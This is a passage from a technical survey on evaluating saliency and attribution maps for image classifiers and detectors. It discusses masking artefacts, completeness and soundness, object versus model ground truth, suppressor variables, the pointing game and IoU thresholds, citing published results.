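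Overlap has no such certificate, because a set $S$ that brings down both labels proves only part of the claim. The labels must also not be disjoint. Someone could merge the separate sets for "baseball" and "ballplayer" and present the result as overlap. To detect this, a checker might have to try every way of dividing $S$, and $n$ segments have $2^n$ subsets, more than a million when $n$ is 20. Even that search would not be conclusive, because the definition allows any set of pixels, not just whole segments.

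Mummani and colleagues propose a greedy search that grows a region one segment at a time, choosing segments whose removal lowers one label's score much more than the other's. They tried it on a merged set for "aircraft carrier" and "projectile", and it recovered two separate sets, which showed that the claim of overlap was false. The search took about 900 seconds per pair of labels on a laptop, compared with 15 seconds for the ordinary disjointness search. If it finds nothing, that does not prove the labels overlap.

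### What blacking out does to the network

These tests assume that blacking out an object removes its evidence and does little else. Mummani and colleagues find that their way of removing pixels works well in practice, though they do not claim it is the only correct one. They set pixels to zero after the network's preprocessing, which for VGG-16 includes subtracting the dataset's average, so the "black" areas are an average colour. The network was not trained on pictures with blanked-out areas of either kind.

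In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm and gave the result to ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Whether they removed the most important regions, the least important or random ones, the network gave a wrong answer such as "crossword puzzle" or "jigsaw puzzle", apparently because it was responding to the pattern of black squares. Across many ImageNet pictures, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze" and "carton". Once a quarter of the picture was removed, its predictions had little to do with what remained.

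General damage to recognition is a more serious problem for overlap than for disjointness. Two labels count as disjoint only if one of them keeps its probability in each blackout, so a blackout that ruined recognition altogether would fail the test. Overlap requires both probabilities to fall, which general damage would also cause. In the ridgeback picture, almost 99% of the probability ended up on other classes. A useful control would be to black out a similar area away from the dog and check that both breeds keep their probabilities.

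Jain and colleagues recommend vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of separate patches. A tester can drop the unwanted patches instead of painting over them, and the transformer they tested kept its original predictions even when large parts of the picture were missing. The three networks that Mummani and colleagues tested are convolutional and cannot drop patches. Retraining a convolutional network on pictures with missing patches also reduces the problem, but the tester is then explaining a different network. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes a calibration step to correct the shift in predictions.

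### Complete and sound masks

Another approach keeps the highlighted pixels and hides the rest. If the network still gives the same answer, testers often conclude that those pixels explain it. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) object that a mask can also produce answers the network did not give for the full picture. In one example, the network gave "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" at most 0.00001. A mask designed to support "frog" raised the average probability of "frog" to 0.71, because the positions of the grey pixels can themselves carry a signal. Gupta and colleagues still maintain that image networks generally "continue to work fine on masked inputs", which is hard to reconcile with the results of Jain and colleagues.

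The frog example also shows a weakness in the definition of disjointness. If any pattern of pixels is allowed, some pattern might separate two labels for the same dog by creating artefacts. Restricting the search to whole segments makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

Gupta and colleagues require a map to support each class about as strongly as the network does. For a map $m$, let $g_c(m)$ be the average probability of class $c$ when only the highest-ranked pixels remain and the rest are grey, averaged over every possible number of remaining pixels. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ no greater than 1, the map is α-complete if $g_c(m)$ is not too low and β-sound if it is not too high:

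$$g_c(m) \ge \alpha\, p_c(x), \qquad g_c(m) \le \frac{1}{\beta}\, p_c(x) .$$

In their example, the network gave a picture 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". They compared two versions of their own method, which learns a separate mask for each class, with an earlier method by Phang, Park and Geras. The last two columns give the lower of the two classes' scores, where 1 is best.

| Method | $g$ for "desk" | $g$ for "desktop computer" | Completeness | Soundness |
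|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned masks, strong smoothing | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Learned masks, weak smoothing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Phang, Park and Geras | 0.43 | about 0.08 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

Weak smoothing gives the most complete masks, but the mask for "desktop computer" more than doubles the network's confidence in that class compared with the full picture.

Phang, Park and Geras's method scores well on soundness partly because it returns the same mask for every class, so it never produces a mask meant to support an unlikely one. When Gupta and colleagues made their own method do the same, its soundness rose sharply and its completeness did not fall. A method can therefore score well on soundness even if its masks don't depend on the target class.

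Gupta and colleagues also tried pictures containing both elephants and zebras, and ImageNet pictures that have two true labels according to Beyer and colleagues. The network often strongly favoured one label, but Gupta and colleagues' method still produced a different, sensible mask for each label. The earlier method returned one mask covering both objects. They give these results as examples, without scores. Beyer and colleagues' labels also do not distinguish two objects from two names for the same object, and different masks would be no improvement for a laptop also labelled "notebook".

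They leave open how to define soundness when several labels are true. Suppose the network gives "elephant" 0.95 and "zebra" 0.02, and a mask that isolates the zebra raises the average probability of "zebra" to 0.60. The mask is correct, but its soundness is only $0.02/0.60 \approx 0.03$, because hiding the elephant removed the zebra's main competitor. If the picture instead shows one laptop, with "laptop" and "notebook" at 0.5 each, a mask that keeps the laptop can leave both near 0.5 and score almost perfectly. The measure thus penalises a correct map when the labels name two objects but not when they name the same object. Sigmoid outputs would remove the direct competition between classes, but no published reply to Gupta and colleagues' paper or Mummani and colleagues' seems to work out a version of the measure that uses them.

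## Where the object is and what the model used

Blacking out parts of a picture shows which pixels a network's scores depend on. Many tests of attribution maps skip this step and use the labelled object's location as the correct answer.

The **object ground truth** for a class is the set of pixels that show an object of that class. It depends only on the picture and the class. The **model ground truth** records how much each part of the picture contributed to the score that a particular network gave the class. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, measure it by removing one part at a time. For a part $S_j$ of picture $x$ and the score $f_c$ of class $c$, the contribution is

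$$g_j = f_c(x) - f_c(x \setminus S_j),$$

where $x \setminus S_j$ is the picture without that part. If a tester swaps in a different network, the object ground truth stays the same, but the model ground truth may change completely.

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, illustrate the difference between where an object is and what the model used with a network that detects baseball bats. The network might infer the bat from a hitter and a glove, even though people would expect it to rely on the bat itself. A correct map would then highlight the hitter and the glove, but would be counted as wrong if scored against a mask of the bat. If the map puts 50% of its attribution on the hitter, 40% on the glove and the rest on the grass, its mass fraction is 0 against a mask of the bat and 0.90 against a mask of the hitter and glove. A faulty method that put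 90% on the bat would score 0.90 against the bat mask, even though the network did not use the bat.

The network could also use the glove when a hitter is present and the bat otherwise, which Kim and colleagues call conditional reliance. The correct mask then changes from picture to picture, even for the same network and class. They add that finding such unexpected behavior is one of the main reasons for using attribution maps, so object masks are least reliable where the maps would be most useful. The problem is worse in pictures with several objects, because objects that often appear together are good evidence for one another.

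### Plausibility and fidelity

In the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, an explanation has *plausibility* if it matches what people expect, and *fidelity* if it reflects the model's true reasoning. Fidelity covers both correctness and completeness, so a map lacks it if it highlights something the model ignored or omits something the model used. Comparing a map with the object ground truth tests its plausibility, and comparing it with the model ground truth tests its fidelity.

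The review lists 119 sources that compare explanations with a ground truth supplied by a dataset. People annotated the data in 69 of them, and the data are synthetic in the other 50. Dembinsky and colleagues hold that synthetic data can test fidelity if the way the data were made allows only one valid reason for each label. However, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues separate the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influence the model, and a designer controls only those that determine the label. Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge that linking the two requires assuming that a model with accurate predictions follows the intended reasoning. The bat detector could violate this assumption and still be right almost every time. Testing only on correct and confident predictions, as one study in the review recommends, would not expose the violation.

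### From an uninformative background to a mask

A designer can make it more credible that the model used the object by removing other cues to the class. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed geometric shapes on crowded scenes from the "Where's Waldo?" picture books. The six classes are filled and empty circles, squares and triangles. Colour, rotation, size and position vary at random, and some shapes are very small. All six classes have the same distribution of backgrounds. The four networks, two older convolutional designs and two recent designs including a transformer, reached about 99% accuracy.

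The case for using the shape's outline as model ground truth has four steps:

1. The background carries no information about the class.
2. The network nearly always names the class correctly in new pictures.
3. The network must therefore use the shape.
4. A correct map must therefore lie on the shape, and attribution anywhere else is an error.

The design supports the first step well because the test backgrounds do not appear in the training set. A network that had learned a chance link between one scene and one class could not use it in the test. Ordinary photographs do not prevent this kind of shortcut. Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of bird species that appear only in front of trees, which a network could classify accurately without using much detail from the bird.

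The third step follows from the first two, and the accuracy figure shows how firmly. If the six classes are equally common, a network that ignored the shape would be right one time in six. A network that ignored it in a share $q$ of pictures and was right in all the others would have an accuracy of

$$1 - q + \frac{q}{6} = 1 - \frac{5q}{6} .$$

At 99% accuracy, $q$ is 1.2%. The network can therefore have ignored the shape in about one picture in 80 at most.

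The fourth step is weaker, because a network that uses the shape may also use other things. Domeniconi and colleagues write that, since background features do not predict the class, "including them in the attribution is definitely an error". But accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, whereas an attribution map explains the size of one score. Suppose a picture of a filled circle also contains a beach ball, which raises the score for "filled circle" from 7 to 8, while every other class scores below 2. The network classifies the picture correctly with or without the ball. By the formula above, the ball still contributed 1 to the score, so a map that gives it some attribution is correct.

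Recognising a shape also requires some pixels outside it. The pixels just beyond its edge matter because a shape is visible only where it contrasts with its surroundings. An empty circle differs from a filled one because the scene shows through its middle, so a mask that covers only the painted line leaves out part of the evidence that the circle is empty.

### Using an object without using all of it

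The fourth step has another gap, which Arras and colleagues also found in IoU: a network may rely on only part of an object. One sharp corner may be enough to distinguish a triangle from a square or a circle. Domeniconi and colleagues compare each map $a$ with the mask $m$, written as 1 on the shape and 0 elsewhere, by cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(a, m) = \frac{a \cdot m}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert} .$$

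A map spread evenly over only a fraction $r$ of the shape scores $\sqrt{r}$. A map spread evenly over the whole shape and a background area $b$ times as large scores $1/\sqrt{1+b}$. A map that highlights a quarter of the shape therefore scores 0.5, the same as one that highlights the whole shape plus three times its area of background. The first map may be exactly right about a network that uses one corner of the shape, while the second wrongly puts 75% of its attribution on the background. Mass fraction distinguishes the two, scoring the first 1.00 and the second 0.25.

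Tjoa and Guan (2022), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, address the gap by giving parts of the mask different values. They generated pictures of simple cells in which, for example, one class differs from another only by a bar across the cell. Their reference map gives 0.9 to distinguishing features such as the bar, 0.4 to the rest of the cell and 0 to the background. This is closer to what a network needs for the task, but it still depends on the designers' judgement of which features distinguish the classes. Tjoa and Guan concede that there may be no unique way to define these features, and a network could still recognise a cell by a feature they did not choose.

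### One shape per picture

Each picture presumably holds one shape. Domeniconi and colleagues do not state the number, but they refer to "the geometric figure" in the singular and assign each picture one of six classes. The Waldo scenes are full of people and objects, but none of these belongs to a class. The dataset therefore tests whether a method can find a small target among distractions. Like the photograph of a dog alone, it cannot show whether a method is class-discriminative.

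Adding a second shape to each picture would require a second mask and a way to keep the shapes from becoming evidence about each other. If a designer picked two different shapes at random from the six for each picture, a filled circle would appear in one third of all pictures but in only one fifth of those containing an empty square. A network could then lower its score for "filled circle" when an empty square is present, and a correct map for "filled circle" would show the square as evidence against it. The first step of the argument would hold for the other shapes as well as the background only if the designer decided independently whether each shape appears.

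### Which label-free scores agreed with the mask

Domeniconi and colleagues built the dataset mainly to judge scores that need no mask, since these are often the only option for real photographs. They ran ten attribution methods on the four networks and calculated how strongly each label-free score correlated with cosine similarity to the mask. The main scores were:

- **Average Drop** multiplies the picture by the map, so that only highlighted areas stay bright, and measures how far the class probability falls. A smaller fall is better.
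- **ROAD** removes pixels in order of attribution, once from the most important down and once from the least important up, and fills the gaps with noisy values based on the surroundings. The score is the average difference between the two resulting class probabilities when 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels are gone.
- **ADCC** combines Average Drop with two other measures. Complexity is the amount of attribution in the map, and less is better. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a new map computed from the masked picture.
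- **ARCC**, their own proposal, replaces Average Drop in ADCC with ROAD:

$$\text{ARCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1} .$$

ARCC correlated best with the mask, and Average Drop correlated worst. Average Drop also came last on FunnyBirds, a dataset of synthetic birds in which experimenters measure each body part's importance by removing it.

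The poor result for Average Drop is convincing because its cause is clear. A map that gives every pixel the value 1 leaves the picture unchanged, so the probability does not fall and the map gets a perfect score. Adding irrelevant background to a map rarely worsens its score. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels also scored comparably to real methods on Average Drop and ADCC, but it scored low on ROAD and ARCC.

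The evidence for ARCC over ROAD is weaker. ARCC's complexity term gives compact maps higher scores, and many of the shapes are small, so part of its advantage may come from the dataset. The two performed about equally on FunnyBirds. ARCC does detect one fault that ROAD cannot, because ROAD depends only on how a map ranks the pixels. When Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a map to the power 1/8, which makes faint areas much brighter without changing the ranking, ROAD stayed at 0.71 while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

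### Features that only cancel noise

A background that carries no information about the class on its own can still make a network more accurate. Let $s$ be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let $d$ be the lighting, which varies independently of the class with a standard deviation of 3. A pixel on the object has brightness $x_1 = s + d$, and a pixel on the background has brightness $x_2 = d$. If the lighting follows a normal distribution, guessing the class from the sign of $x_1$ is right only 63% of the time, and guessing from $x_2$ alone is no better than chance. But $x_1 - x_2 = s$, so a network that subtracts $x_2$ from $x_1$ is always right. A feature like $x_2$, which has no association with the class but helps a model remove noise, is called a **suppressor variable**.

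An accurate account of this network has to mention the background. In a picture with $s = 1$ and $d = -3$, the pixels are $x_1 = -2$ and $x_2 = -3$, and the output is 1. If removing a pixel means setting it to 0, the object pixel contributes −2 and the background pixel contributes +3. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the same values. All the positive attribution falls on the background, so the mass fraction for a mask of the object is 0, even though the map describes the network's arithmetic exactly.

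Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, would still call the attribution on $x_2$ a false positive. They count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the class or linked to it by construction. They consider it undesirable to credit a pure suppressor because people often expect an explanation to identify features that are truly related to what the model predicts. A doctor who saw the background of a scan highlighted might conclude that it contained a sign of disease.

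Their rule differs from both the object mask and the model ground truth:

| Part of the picture | In the object mask | Informative on its own | Used by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat that the network ignores | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hitter and glove from which it infers the bat | No | Yes | Yes |
| Background brightness that it uses to correct for lighting | No | No | Yes |

To test methods against this rule, Clark and colleagues generated pictures of 64 by 64 pixels containing T-shaped and L-shaped blocks, with noise added. In one version the noise at each pixel is independent. In another the noise is smoothed, so the noise beside a block is correlated with the noise on it, and pixels beside the block can serve as suppressors. In two of the four tasks, a T in one fixed place indicates one class and an L in another place indicates the other class. Because the absence of the T is as informative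 as the presence of the L, the mask for these tasks covers both places in every picture, including the empty one, which an ordinary object mask would leave out.

Clark and colleagues tested sixteen attribution methods, and in most cases the scores were lower with smoothed noise. They attribute the drop to suppressors, but suppressors may not explain all of it, because they also changed the strength of the blocks between versions. In the task with the clearest drop, where the blocks move and rotate, the block had a weight of 0.575 with independent noise and 0.375 with smoothed noise.

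With smoothed noise, a simple edge-detecting filter beat nearly all the methods in two tasks, although it has no access to the network. A map can therefore agree with a mask because the object stands out, regardless of what the network used. *Feature salience* (2026) argues more generally that attribution depends more on a feature's visual prominence than on its usefulness for the task. Testers who rely on a mask should therefore report an edge filter's score alongside those of the attribution methods.

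The association rule is hard to apply when the class depends on a relation between objects. In another of the tasks, every picture contains both blocks, each brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match. Each block is bright in half the pictures of either class, so no pixel is informative on its own. A strict test of each pixel's association with the class would therefore leave the mask empty. Clark and colleagues keep both blocks in the mask because the task is built so that the class depends on them. *cc-Shapley* (2026) likewise argues that measuring each feature alone is insufficient, even though it avoids crediting irrelevant features.

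These blocks are hard to distinguish from a suppressor by statistics alone, because each block, like a suppressor, is informative only in combination with another feature. *cc-Shapley* explains suppression through causes. The class and the lighting both affect the object's brightness, so once that brightness is known, the lighting provides information about the class. In the example above, $x_1 = -2$ leaves the class uncertain until $d = -3$ shows that $s$ must be 1. The blocks differ from a suppressor because the class determines whether they match, but it does not affect the lighting. The maker of a synthetic dataset knows these causal relations, whereas someone working with photographs usually has to assume them.

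The dispute matters more in practice for photographs than for scenes with opaque shapes pasted onto them. In a photograph, the same light falls on the object and its surroundings, so the background can help a network correct for the lighting. *Feature salience* also gives the example of a watermark that overlaps an object, which a network could use to remove the mark from the object. When an opaque shape is pasted onto a Waldo scene, the scene doesn't affect the shape's pixels, so there is no such noise to cancel. The shape's outline is therefore a better stand-in for model ground truth than an equally precise outline in a photograph.

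## Photographs in which every object is annotated

Photographs give a tester less control than generated scenes over what a network can use, but they are the kind of picture that people want explained. PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, two datasets made for object detection, give the location of every object of their listed classes. They therefore supply a separate mask for each class in the picture, which is what was needed in the dog-and-bicycle example.

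VOC lists only 20 object classes and COCO only 80, and neither records objects outside its list. COCO has a class for sinks but none for taps, so the scoring program cannot distinguish a map that highlights the tap from one that highlights the wall.

### How the pointing game works

In the pointing game, Zhang and colleagues made one map for each class that the annotators had recorded in a picture, regardless of what the network predicted. A map's peak still counted as a hit if it was up to 15 pixels outside an object. They calculated the accuracy for each class and then averaged over the classes, which gives rare and common classes equal weight. They used the 4,952 test pictures of VOC 2007 and 40,137 validation pictures from COCO. The COCO run required about 116,000 maps, an average of nearly three per picture.

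They added the 15-pixel margin because one of the methods, CAM (a forerunner of Grad-CAM), produces maps only seven cells across on the shorter side. The margin helps most with small objects. A square object 30 pixels wide becomes a target 60 pixels wide, with four times the area.

The margin also makes neighbouring objects harder to tell apart, since one peak between them can count for both. VOC has this problem even without the margin because its masks are boxes. The boxes around a horse and its rider overlap, so a peak on the rider's leg is a hit for both "horse" and "person". The $1/n$ limit on unchanging maps therefore does not apply to such pairs.

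### Why the network needs a new output layer

A network trained on ImageNet has no output for many of these classes. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which tests attribution methods on a later edition of VOC, matches each VOC class to its closest ImageNet class, such as "sorrel" for "horse". It drops "person" because ImageNet has no suitable equivalent, which removes many of the pairs that make VOC useful. The remaining test set has 2,743 picture-class pairs from 2,293 pictures, so at most 450 pictures, about a fifth, contribute more than one class.

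Zhang and colleagues instead replaced the output layer and trained the new one on the VOC or COCO training pictures with a multi-label loss. This gives every listed class an output and avoids softmax, which pushes one object's score down when the label is for another. They used only the names of the classes present, not their locations, and kept the earlier layers' ImageNet weights unchanged.

The score therefore depends on both the method and the network. Gairola and colleagues found that retraining a final layer can change localisation a great deal, and the rest of the network matters too. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi repeated the pointing game with two networks from Zhang's team in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019). On the harder VOC pictures, Grad-CAM scored 74.0% with VGG-16, compared with 66.5% for the contrastive version of Zhang's method.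 With ResNet-50, the two were almost level at 82.3% and 82.1%. Fong and colleagues' method scored highest with VGG-16 but lower than both with ResNet-50.

Their results also show how much scores can depend on implementation. For the contrastive method on VGG-16, they matched the original VOC score to within 0.1 points. For Deconvolution, an early gradient-based method, they obtained 67.5%, while Zhang and colleagues had reported 75.5% using an improved version and blurring its maps.

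### The difficult subset

Zhang and colleagues reported a second score for a "difficult" subset to reduce the advantage of large, central objects. A picture is in the subset for a given class if objects of that class cover less than a quarter of the picture and it contains at least one other listed class. The table gives their results for GoogleNet, in per cent.

| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
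|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Zhang's method, plain | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Zhang's method, contrastive | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

Scores drop sharply on the difficult VOC pictures and less on COCO, where most pictures are already crowded. The gaps between methods are also wider on the difficult subset. The contrastive version leads the plain one by 5.8 points on all of VOC and by 11.9 on the difficult pictures.

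The contrastive version gives each class an imaginary opposite, such as "non-elephant", whose weights are those of "elephant" with the signs reversed. Subtracting the opposite's map removes whatever supports both. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same subtraction to Deconvolution, its score on the difficult VOC pictures rose from 49.4% to 67.7%. This subset therefore largely measures whether a method can separate one class from another.

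It measures this imperfectly because it selects pairs of a picture and a class rather than whole pictures. Suppose a small dog sits on a sofa that fills 40% of the picture. The subset includes the picture for "dog" but not for "sofa". A method that highlights the dog for every class gets full marks on this picture because it is not tested on "sofa".

This may partly explain why Guided Backprop scored as high as 59.4% on the difficult VOC pictures with ResNet-50 in the tests by Fong and colleagues. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) recounts earlier findings that Gradient, Deconvolution and Guided Backprop tend to produce much the same map for every class. If every picture contributed two classes with separate masks, and all pairs counted equally, a map that stayed the same for every class could score at most 50%.

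A stricter rule would pass a picture only if the map's peak for each class falls inside that class's mask. A map that stays the same for every class would then score zero on pictures whose class masks do not overlap. The rule requires no new annotation because VOC and COCO already contain the masks.

Selvaraju and colleagues made a similar comparison using human judgments instead of masks. They chose VOC pictures with exactly two annotated classes, made a map for each class and asked 43 online workers which of the two classes a map showed. The workers were right 44.44% of the time with Guided Backprop, no better than guessing, and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map. The experiment covered only 90 picture-class pairs, but each one required workers to tell apart two objects in the same scene.

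### Classes that are absent

The pointing game tests only classes that are present, so it can't detect when a method produces a map with high values for "zebra" in a picture of a kitchen. Selvaraju and colleagues changed the protocol to include such cases. They computed maps for the network's five highest-ranked classes, present or not, and treated a class as rejected if the highest value in its map fell below a threshold. Rejecting an absent class counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% on this version and the contrastive method 60.30%, although the contrastive method had led on the original test when Zhang and colleagues introduced it.

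The two methods scale their maps differently, which helps explain the result. The contrastive method scales two maps to the same fixed total before subtracting one from the other, so weak and strong evidence for a class can yield maps of similar brightness. Selvaraju and colleagues observed that it highlights arbitrary regions for classes that the network predicts but the picture lacks. Grad-CAM does not rescale its map this way, and its map is empty when there is no positive evidence. If a tester rescales any method's map to run from 0 to 1, the method can no longer reject a class, because the map's peak is always 1.

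Scores on the modified test need their own baseline. COCO pictures contain just under three listed classes on average, so even with a perfect classifier, an average of at least two of the five highest-ranked classes are absent. If the test used the same COCO pictures as the original, a method that rejected every prediction would be correct at least 42% of the time. Always pointing at the centre scores only 27.7% in the original game, so a score of 60.30% on the modified test is less impressive than it looks.

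The test also requires every object to be labelled. On a single-label dataset, a map that correctly located an unlabelled bicycle would count as a failure to reject.

Even with complete labels, an absent class should not always get an empty map. When a network wrongly gives the class a high score, something in the picture raised that score, and a good map should show what it was. Cai's map for "hammerhead" did so by highlighting the tail of a tiger shark, but the modified protocol would have scored an empty map higher. Requiring an empty map is reasonable when the absent class ranks fifth with a negligible score, but not when the network is confident that the class is present.

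The original pointing game has the opposite mismatch, because it tests maps for classes that are present even if the network missed them. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" about $10^{-16}$. Grad-CAM still located both animals. They present this as robustness, and the pointing game would count two hits, but neither map helps explain why the network predicted "airliner". Testers can report a separate score for the classes that the network recognised, which shows how much of the overall score comes from classes it missed.

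### Ties at the peak

A pointing hit is defined for a map with one highest pixel, but in many maps hundreds of pixels tie for the highest value. LIME and its relative KernelSHAP give a single value to each patch of similar pixels, and some methods for vision transformers give one value to each square of 16 by 16 pixels. Quantus, a widely used program for scoring attribution maps, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies in the mask, so a large patch can score a hit even if it barely overlaps the object.

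*Playing the Network Backward* measures the effect on 565 pictures from ImageNet-S, whose masks outline the labelled object. It compares the usual rule with two alternatives. One draws a single pixel at random from those that tie for the maximum. The other first averages every map over the same grid of 16-by-16-pixel cells. These are the hit rates for some of the methods on a vision transformer:

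| Method | Tied pixels at the peak (median) | Any tied pixel | One random pixel | Common grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,031 | 0.961 | 0.833 | 0.903 |
| LIME | 1,104 | 0.897 | 0.693 | 0.786 |
| TIBAV (transformer method) | 256 | 0.878 | 0.784 | 0.878 |
| LRP-γ (a version of LRP) | 1 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.968 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 1 | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.835 |

KernelSHAP scored highest under the usual rule, but LRP-γ scored higher than KernelSHAP under both alternatives. The common grid also narrowed the differences between the leading methods' scores. With VGG-16, the gap between the best and worst methods shrank from 0.28 to 0.14, and LRP-γ, which had been last at 0.692, came within 0.02 of the best score.

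The grid does not make the test stricter. TIBAV's maps already have cells of this size, and its score stayed at 0.878, as under the lenient rule. Averaging within grid cells therefore gives every method the allowance that only the coarse ones had before. It also removes isolated bright pixels, which explains why SmoothGrad gains so much.

Most of these pictures are tests of one labelled object. In a crowded scene, a large patch or cell is more likely to touch two objects, so the lenient rule could hide a failure to separate them. Drawing one pixel at random is safer there, although it penalises a method whose best patch covers the object and a little background. Reporting the random-pixel score beside the common-grid score shows how much a ranking depends on resolution.

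### Thresholds

IoU has a similar weakness because it depends on a threshold. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions, each with an outline of the lesion. LIME ranked fourth, with an IoU of 0.157, when the threshold was 0.3 of the map's range, second at 0.5, and first at 0.7.

LIME's score did not change as the threshold rose, because its maps were in effect already divided into highlighted and unhighlighted areas, so every threshold selected the same pixels. The other methods have graded maps, so their regions shrank. The score for XRAI, which ranks whole regions, fell from 0.278 to 0.148, and Grad-CAM's fell from 0.186 to 0.067.

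Aksoy proposes adding up the IoU over all thresholds:

$$\text{AUC-IoU} = \int_{0.05}^{0.95} \text{IoU}(\tau)\, d\tau .$$

This ranks XRAI first and LIME second. The integral covers a range of only 0.9, so its value is not directly comparable with a single IoU. LIME's constant IoU of 0.1565 becomes 0.1409, and the 10% difference that Aksoy reports for LIME comes entirely from the missing tenth of the range. Dividing the integral by 0.9 would correct this. Aksoy's claim that the threshold can alter rankings by over 200 percentage points describes relative changes in score, not in rank. Integrated Gradients had the largest such change but was last at all three thresholds.

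The lesion pictures do not test images with several objects. In such images, a threshold can hide the fact that a map highlights the wrong object, which is worse than changing the order of methods. Suppose a map for "dog" gives the dog a value of 1 and a bicycle of the same size 0.4. At a threshold of 0.3, both objects count as highlighted and the IoU is 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, only the dog counts and the IoU is 1, so a tester who used only this threshold would miss the error. Mass fraction needs no threshold and is 0.71 for this map.

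### Scoring objects together or one at a time

A picture may also contain several objects of the same class. The pointing game counts a hit on any of them, which suits a classifier because it has one score for "sheep", and one sheep may be enough to raise that score. An IoU computed over all the sheep is stricter, since the map must cover every animal to get a full score.

An object detector returns a separate box and confidence for each animal, so each animal needs its own map and mask. In *Det-LIME*, Zhou, Johnston and Bent (2026) studied detectors on drone photographs of harbour seals and of penguin colonies. Their version of LIME, also called Det-LIME, explains every detection in a picture, whereas ordinary LIME and its other variants explained only the most confident one.

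They scored the methods in two ways. The first covers every detected animal and reuses a LIME variant's single map for all the animals in a picture. The second covers only the animal that the LIME variants explained. The table compares Det-LIME with DLIME, a variant that avoids LIME's random sampling. The area score is the share of a map's pixels above 0.3 that fall inside the animal's box.

| Animals and method | Peak hits, all animals | Peak hits, matched animals | Area score, all animals | Area score, matched animals |
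|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seals, DLIME | 31.3% | 52.0% | 24.2% | 37.3% |
| Seals, Det-LIME | 92.4% | 96.0% | 48.8% | 52.3% |
| Penguins, DLIME | 4.4% | 36.2% | 4.7% | 40.2% |
| Penguins, Det-LIME | 82.2% | 98.9% | 39.3% | 39.8% |

DLIME's score of 4.4% for penguins is low mostly because the full scoring counts many penguins for each map. The full scoring covers 2,720 penguins and the matched scoring covers 279, so there are nearly ten penguins for each map. A map has one peak, which can lie on only one animal unless the boxes overlap, so even a perfect map for each chosen penguin would have scored only about 10%. On the matched animals, DLIME's area score is slightly higher than Det-LIME's.

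Det-LIME keeps a large lead in peak hits after matching, but that lead is hard to interpret. Like LIME, it fits a linear model, but to the combined confidence of all the detections. It then multiplies each patch's coefficient by the share of the patch that lies inside a detected box, and by a factor that fades with distance $d$ from the centre of the box:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d}{r/3}\right),$$

where $r$ is the box's diagonal. The factor is 1 at the centre and 0.22 at a corner. This pulls the peak towards the middle of the detected box whatever the detector relied on, and the test then checks whether the peak lies in the annotated box. A useful control would be to apply the same two factors to the other methods' maps, or to a map with no information in it. Zhou and colleagues evaluated only the complete procedure and leave the contribution of each part to future work.

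They also caution that a map centred on ice beside a seal need not be wrong, since the detector may use the ice. The box factors suppress this kind of evidence, so a map could score higher against the boxes while hiding evidence the detector used.

The scoring depends on the number of outputs. Each explained output should have one mask, which covers all instances of a class for a classifier and a single instance for a detector. Comparing a method that returns one map with one that returns ten requires the matched scoring, because the full scoring mostly measures how many maps a method returns.

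### Masks that record human judgement

An outline marks every pixel of an object as equally important and every pixel outside it as irrelevant. Some researchers have asked people for more than outlines. Saliency-Bench brings together eight datasets with masks that combine several annotators' judgments of which areas are relevant. SalMoN provides graded importance for 588 pictures with several objects, so a reference map can rank one object above another.

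Pooled masks and graded labels carry different information. Suppose three people mark what shows that a picture contains a dog, and all three mark the dog while one also marks its lead. Averaging their masks gives the lead a value of 1/3, which measures disagreement among the annotators, so testers should not expect a map to put a third as much attribution on the lead as on the dog. When a single person grades the lead at 1/3, the grade describes its importance. A tester who compares the whole range of values needs graded labels.

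Grades also need a target class. If people rate the dog 0.9 and the bicycle 0.4 for the picture as a whole, those ratings describe what stands out in the scene. The map for "bicycle" should favour the bicycle, and the map for "dog" may have no reason to include the bicycle, so the ratings suit neither map. Using them for both classes would repeat the fault of the merged mask by rewarding a map that is the same for both classes.

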